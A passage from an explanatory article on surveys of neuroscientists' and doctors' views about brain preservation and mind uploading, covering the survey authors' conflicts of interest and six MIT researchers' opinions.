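In the last part of the survey, the researchers asked respondents how comfortable they would feel discussing these issues publicly with colleagues. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring the stigma attached to uploading, but the paper doesn't report the answers except as one variable in a chart of correlations. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues have put the full set of responses online, so anyone could count them.

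The survey probably makes neuroscientists look more comfortable with mind uploading than they are. Of the 312 people who started it, 82 left before the end. Those who left were similar to those who finished in age, education and publications, but anyone who found the questions silly or embarrassing had a reason to stop.

The team also asked respondents to guess what other neuroscientists would say about decoding memories from a preserved brain. People's guesses closely followed their own answers, with a correlation of 0.76. Someone who thinks their colleagues agree with them has less reason to keep quiet, so this is mild evidence against the idea that believers are hiding their views. The correlation doesn't show how high the guesses were, though. A respondent who answered 80% might have expected 50% from everyone else and still have felt in the minority.

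### Who was asking

All three authors want brain preservation to succeed. Emil Kendziorra runs Tomorrow Biostasis, which sells cryopreservation. According to Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds*, Andrew McKenzie works for Sparks Brain Preservation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston advises the Brain Preservation Foundation. Zeleznikow-Johnston also wrote a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. CryoDAO, an association that funds cryopreservation research, funded the survey, and Kendziorra sits on CryoDAO's board.

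Kendziorra and McKenzie declared these jobs in the preprint, and the survey's questions and answers are public. In Preserving Hope's *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston writes that he is "obviously not a dispassionate scientist here" and invites sceptics to repeat the work and prove him wrong. Researchers with a stake in the result can do little more than that, but their interest still shows in the choice to ask only about brains the method had preserved perfectly. A real client's chances would be lower than the survey's 40%. If only half of all procedures went well, for example, the figure would fall to 20%, even before accounting for the risk that the brain would not stay in its freezer for a century.

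In the spring of 2025, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) put similar questions to 22 people who work in cryonics and brain preservation, for *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*. Of these, 81% agreed with the statement about connections and synaptic strengths, only about ten points more than the neuroscientists. The same proportion said that if the wiring in enough samples of a brain were traceable, they would be more than 95% confident that most long-term memories had survived. The median neuroscientist gave a 41% probability that even some memories would survive. The two groups therefore agree fairly well about where memories are stored but disagree about whether preserving a static structure is enough to keep them.

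Supporters have sometimes claimed more than the survey shows. The forum post *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial* cites the results as evidence that current methods may well preserve a person's identity. The survey had no questions about identity or whether an emulation would be conscious, as Zeleznikow-Johnston points out in a footnote to his blog post. A neuroscientist who agreed with Koch about consciousness or with Pigliucci about copies could have answered 75% to every question.

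The largest limitation is that there was no earlier survey for comparison. The 2024 answers look more favorable than the 2015 articles, but those articles came from two critics, and Denk was already making optimistic forecasts that year. Opinion may have softened, or most neuroscientists may always have thought emulation possible in the distant future and nobody had asked them. Zeleznikow-Johnston told IFLScience that he expects the 40% to "creep up over time". Asking a similar sample the same questions in a few years would test that.

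### What doctors think

The same three researchers surveyed US doctors in October 2025. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports the answers of 334 physicians. They belonged to Sermo, an online network for health workers, and earned $28 or $43 for about 15 minutes. This time the title of the invitation mentioned preservation after death, so doctors with strong feelings about it may have been more likely to take part. The team rejected 41 of the 382 who began the main survey because they finished in under three minutes.

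When asked whether preservation could lead to some form of revival, 27.9% of the doctors said it was plausible and 47.0% implausible. The researchers then described a patient whose brain is preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest, with later scans and biopsies showing it intact down to the synapses and important molecules. The median doctor gave a 25.5% chance that enough of the patient's memory and personality survived for revival to be possible one day. The researchers compare this with the 22% of patients who live long enough to be admitted after resuscitation outside hospital. The 22% is measured, but the 25.5% is a guess about a technology nobody has built.

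Of the doctors surveyed, 49.1% said they were comfortable with a terminally ill patient choosing and paying for preservation, and 30.0% were uncomfortable. Most (70.7%) would allow a doctor to prescribe a blood thinner to a dying patient purely to improve the preservation. For patients who have chosen an assisted death, 44.3% thought the law should allow preservation to begin once the drugs have made the patient unconscious but before the heart stops, and 28.8% were opposed. This is similar to the plan that got Nectome into trouble in 2018, although these patients would already have taken a lethal dose. Nobody polled doctors in 2018, so it is impossible to say whether their views have changed.

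Doctors who knew more about preservation were more optimistic about it. The paper suggests that education could change attitudes, but acknowledges that doctors who already like the idea may be the ones who read about it. Press coverage made the doctors sound keener than they were. Gizmodo reported that neurosurgeons gave a median of 72%, while the paper puts the medians for all specialties at roughly 20% to 30% and warns that the groups were too small to compare.

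### Six people at MIT

The McGovern Institute at MIT has published six of its researchers' opinions on uploading, with their names and photographs.

Ila Fiete, a professor who studies how brains compute, thinks "consciousness transfer could be possible". Fiete points to early studies that combine a wiring diagram with machine learning to work out what individual neurons do. The hard part will be extending this to a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do. Fiete also thinks nobody can stop people pursuing an idea once they have it, and hopes for guardrails.

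Alan Jasanoff, whose book argues that people give the brain too much credit, finds it "hard to imagine how this could be done" at present, but adds "never say never". He also argues that even a complete map of the brain would not easily explain why experiences feel the way they do, and that a virtual mind that escaped bodily suffering might meet virtual versions of it. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a postdoctoral researcher in Fiete's laboratory, accepts that a very detailed simulation could in theory be conscious, although no one could reliably measure whether it was. But she does not want mind uploading, which she calls a "secular repackaging" of the immortal soul, much as Gubrud and Hopkins did. She thinks that investing in digital immortality instead of saving ecosystems is impractical and selfish.

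The other three are doctoral students. Catherine Liang, also in Fiete's laboratory, can imagine a model close enough to someone to be their "digital descendant", but worries that the original person would die while a copy lived on. Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI agents to help map brain wiring, says researchers disagree about how good an emulation has to be. Brown thinks serious work on the question would be good for neuroscience, but that careless work could lead people to give up their health or independence for a model that isn't really them.

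Davy Deng wants to build a digital brain from measurements of small animals. He says that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions whole brain emulation, while in Boston he gets "some suspicious looks". Boston has one of the world's largest concentrations of neuroscientists, so this suggests that the stigma persists among the people whose opinion matters most to the field. It is only one student's impression, but he brings the subject up often and gave a public talk about it at MIT. He thinks both the hype and the suspicion obscure real progress. He also thinks the failure to emulate the worm proves that wiring alone is not enough, and he wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

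Five of the six contributors come from two laboratories, Fiete's and Boyden's, and Deng and Brown work professionally on brain mapping or emulation, so the group doesn't represent MIT, let alone neuroscience. Their views show that scientists can now discuss uploading under their own names on an official website, though three of the six have reservations about whether anyone should want it. We can't tell from the page how many of their colleagues would have declined the invitation.

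### Respectability and its limits

In Georgia Tech's *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* (2025), a psychology professor who studies perception answers a question from a 15-year-old in New Delhi. The professor writes, "I fully expect mind uploading to one day be a reality", but says that today "we're nowhere close". The university's psychology school republished the article, and Slashdot also carried it. The professor chose to explain the subject to teenagers, so they probably did not expect it to damage their academic standing.

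Koene and his colleagues at the Carboncopies Foundation presented a poster at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting in San Diego in November 2025. It described the Brain Emulation Challenge, which gives researchers artificial brain data generated by a model, so that they can test methods of reconstructing circuits against known answers. A poster is a modest achievement at a meeting that displays thousands of them, but the group could openly call its work brain emulation.

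Some of the idea has become respectable under a new name, the "digital twin." IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) describes a digital twin as something that would recreate a single brain and keep its ability to learn and respond like the original. That is nearly a definition of an upload, without the promise of survival. Stanford's Digital Brain Project uses the same term for a much looser model, and The Transmitter found that questions remained about its usefulness and feasibility. Because the term covers both, a scientist who supports digital twins may or may not have uploading in mind.

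Journalists still treat uploading as exotic. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* credits the work to "far-thinking technologists" rather than neuroscientists. Neuroscientists are still arguing about the assumptions behind it. In The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), a podcast episode from 2 December, the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela debate whether brains compute at all. A neuroscientist could reject every comparison between brains and computers and still expect a computer to reproduce a brain's behaviour one day, so emulation depends less directly on the answer than it may seem.
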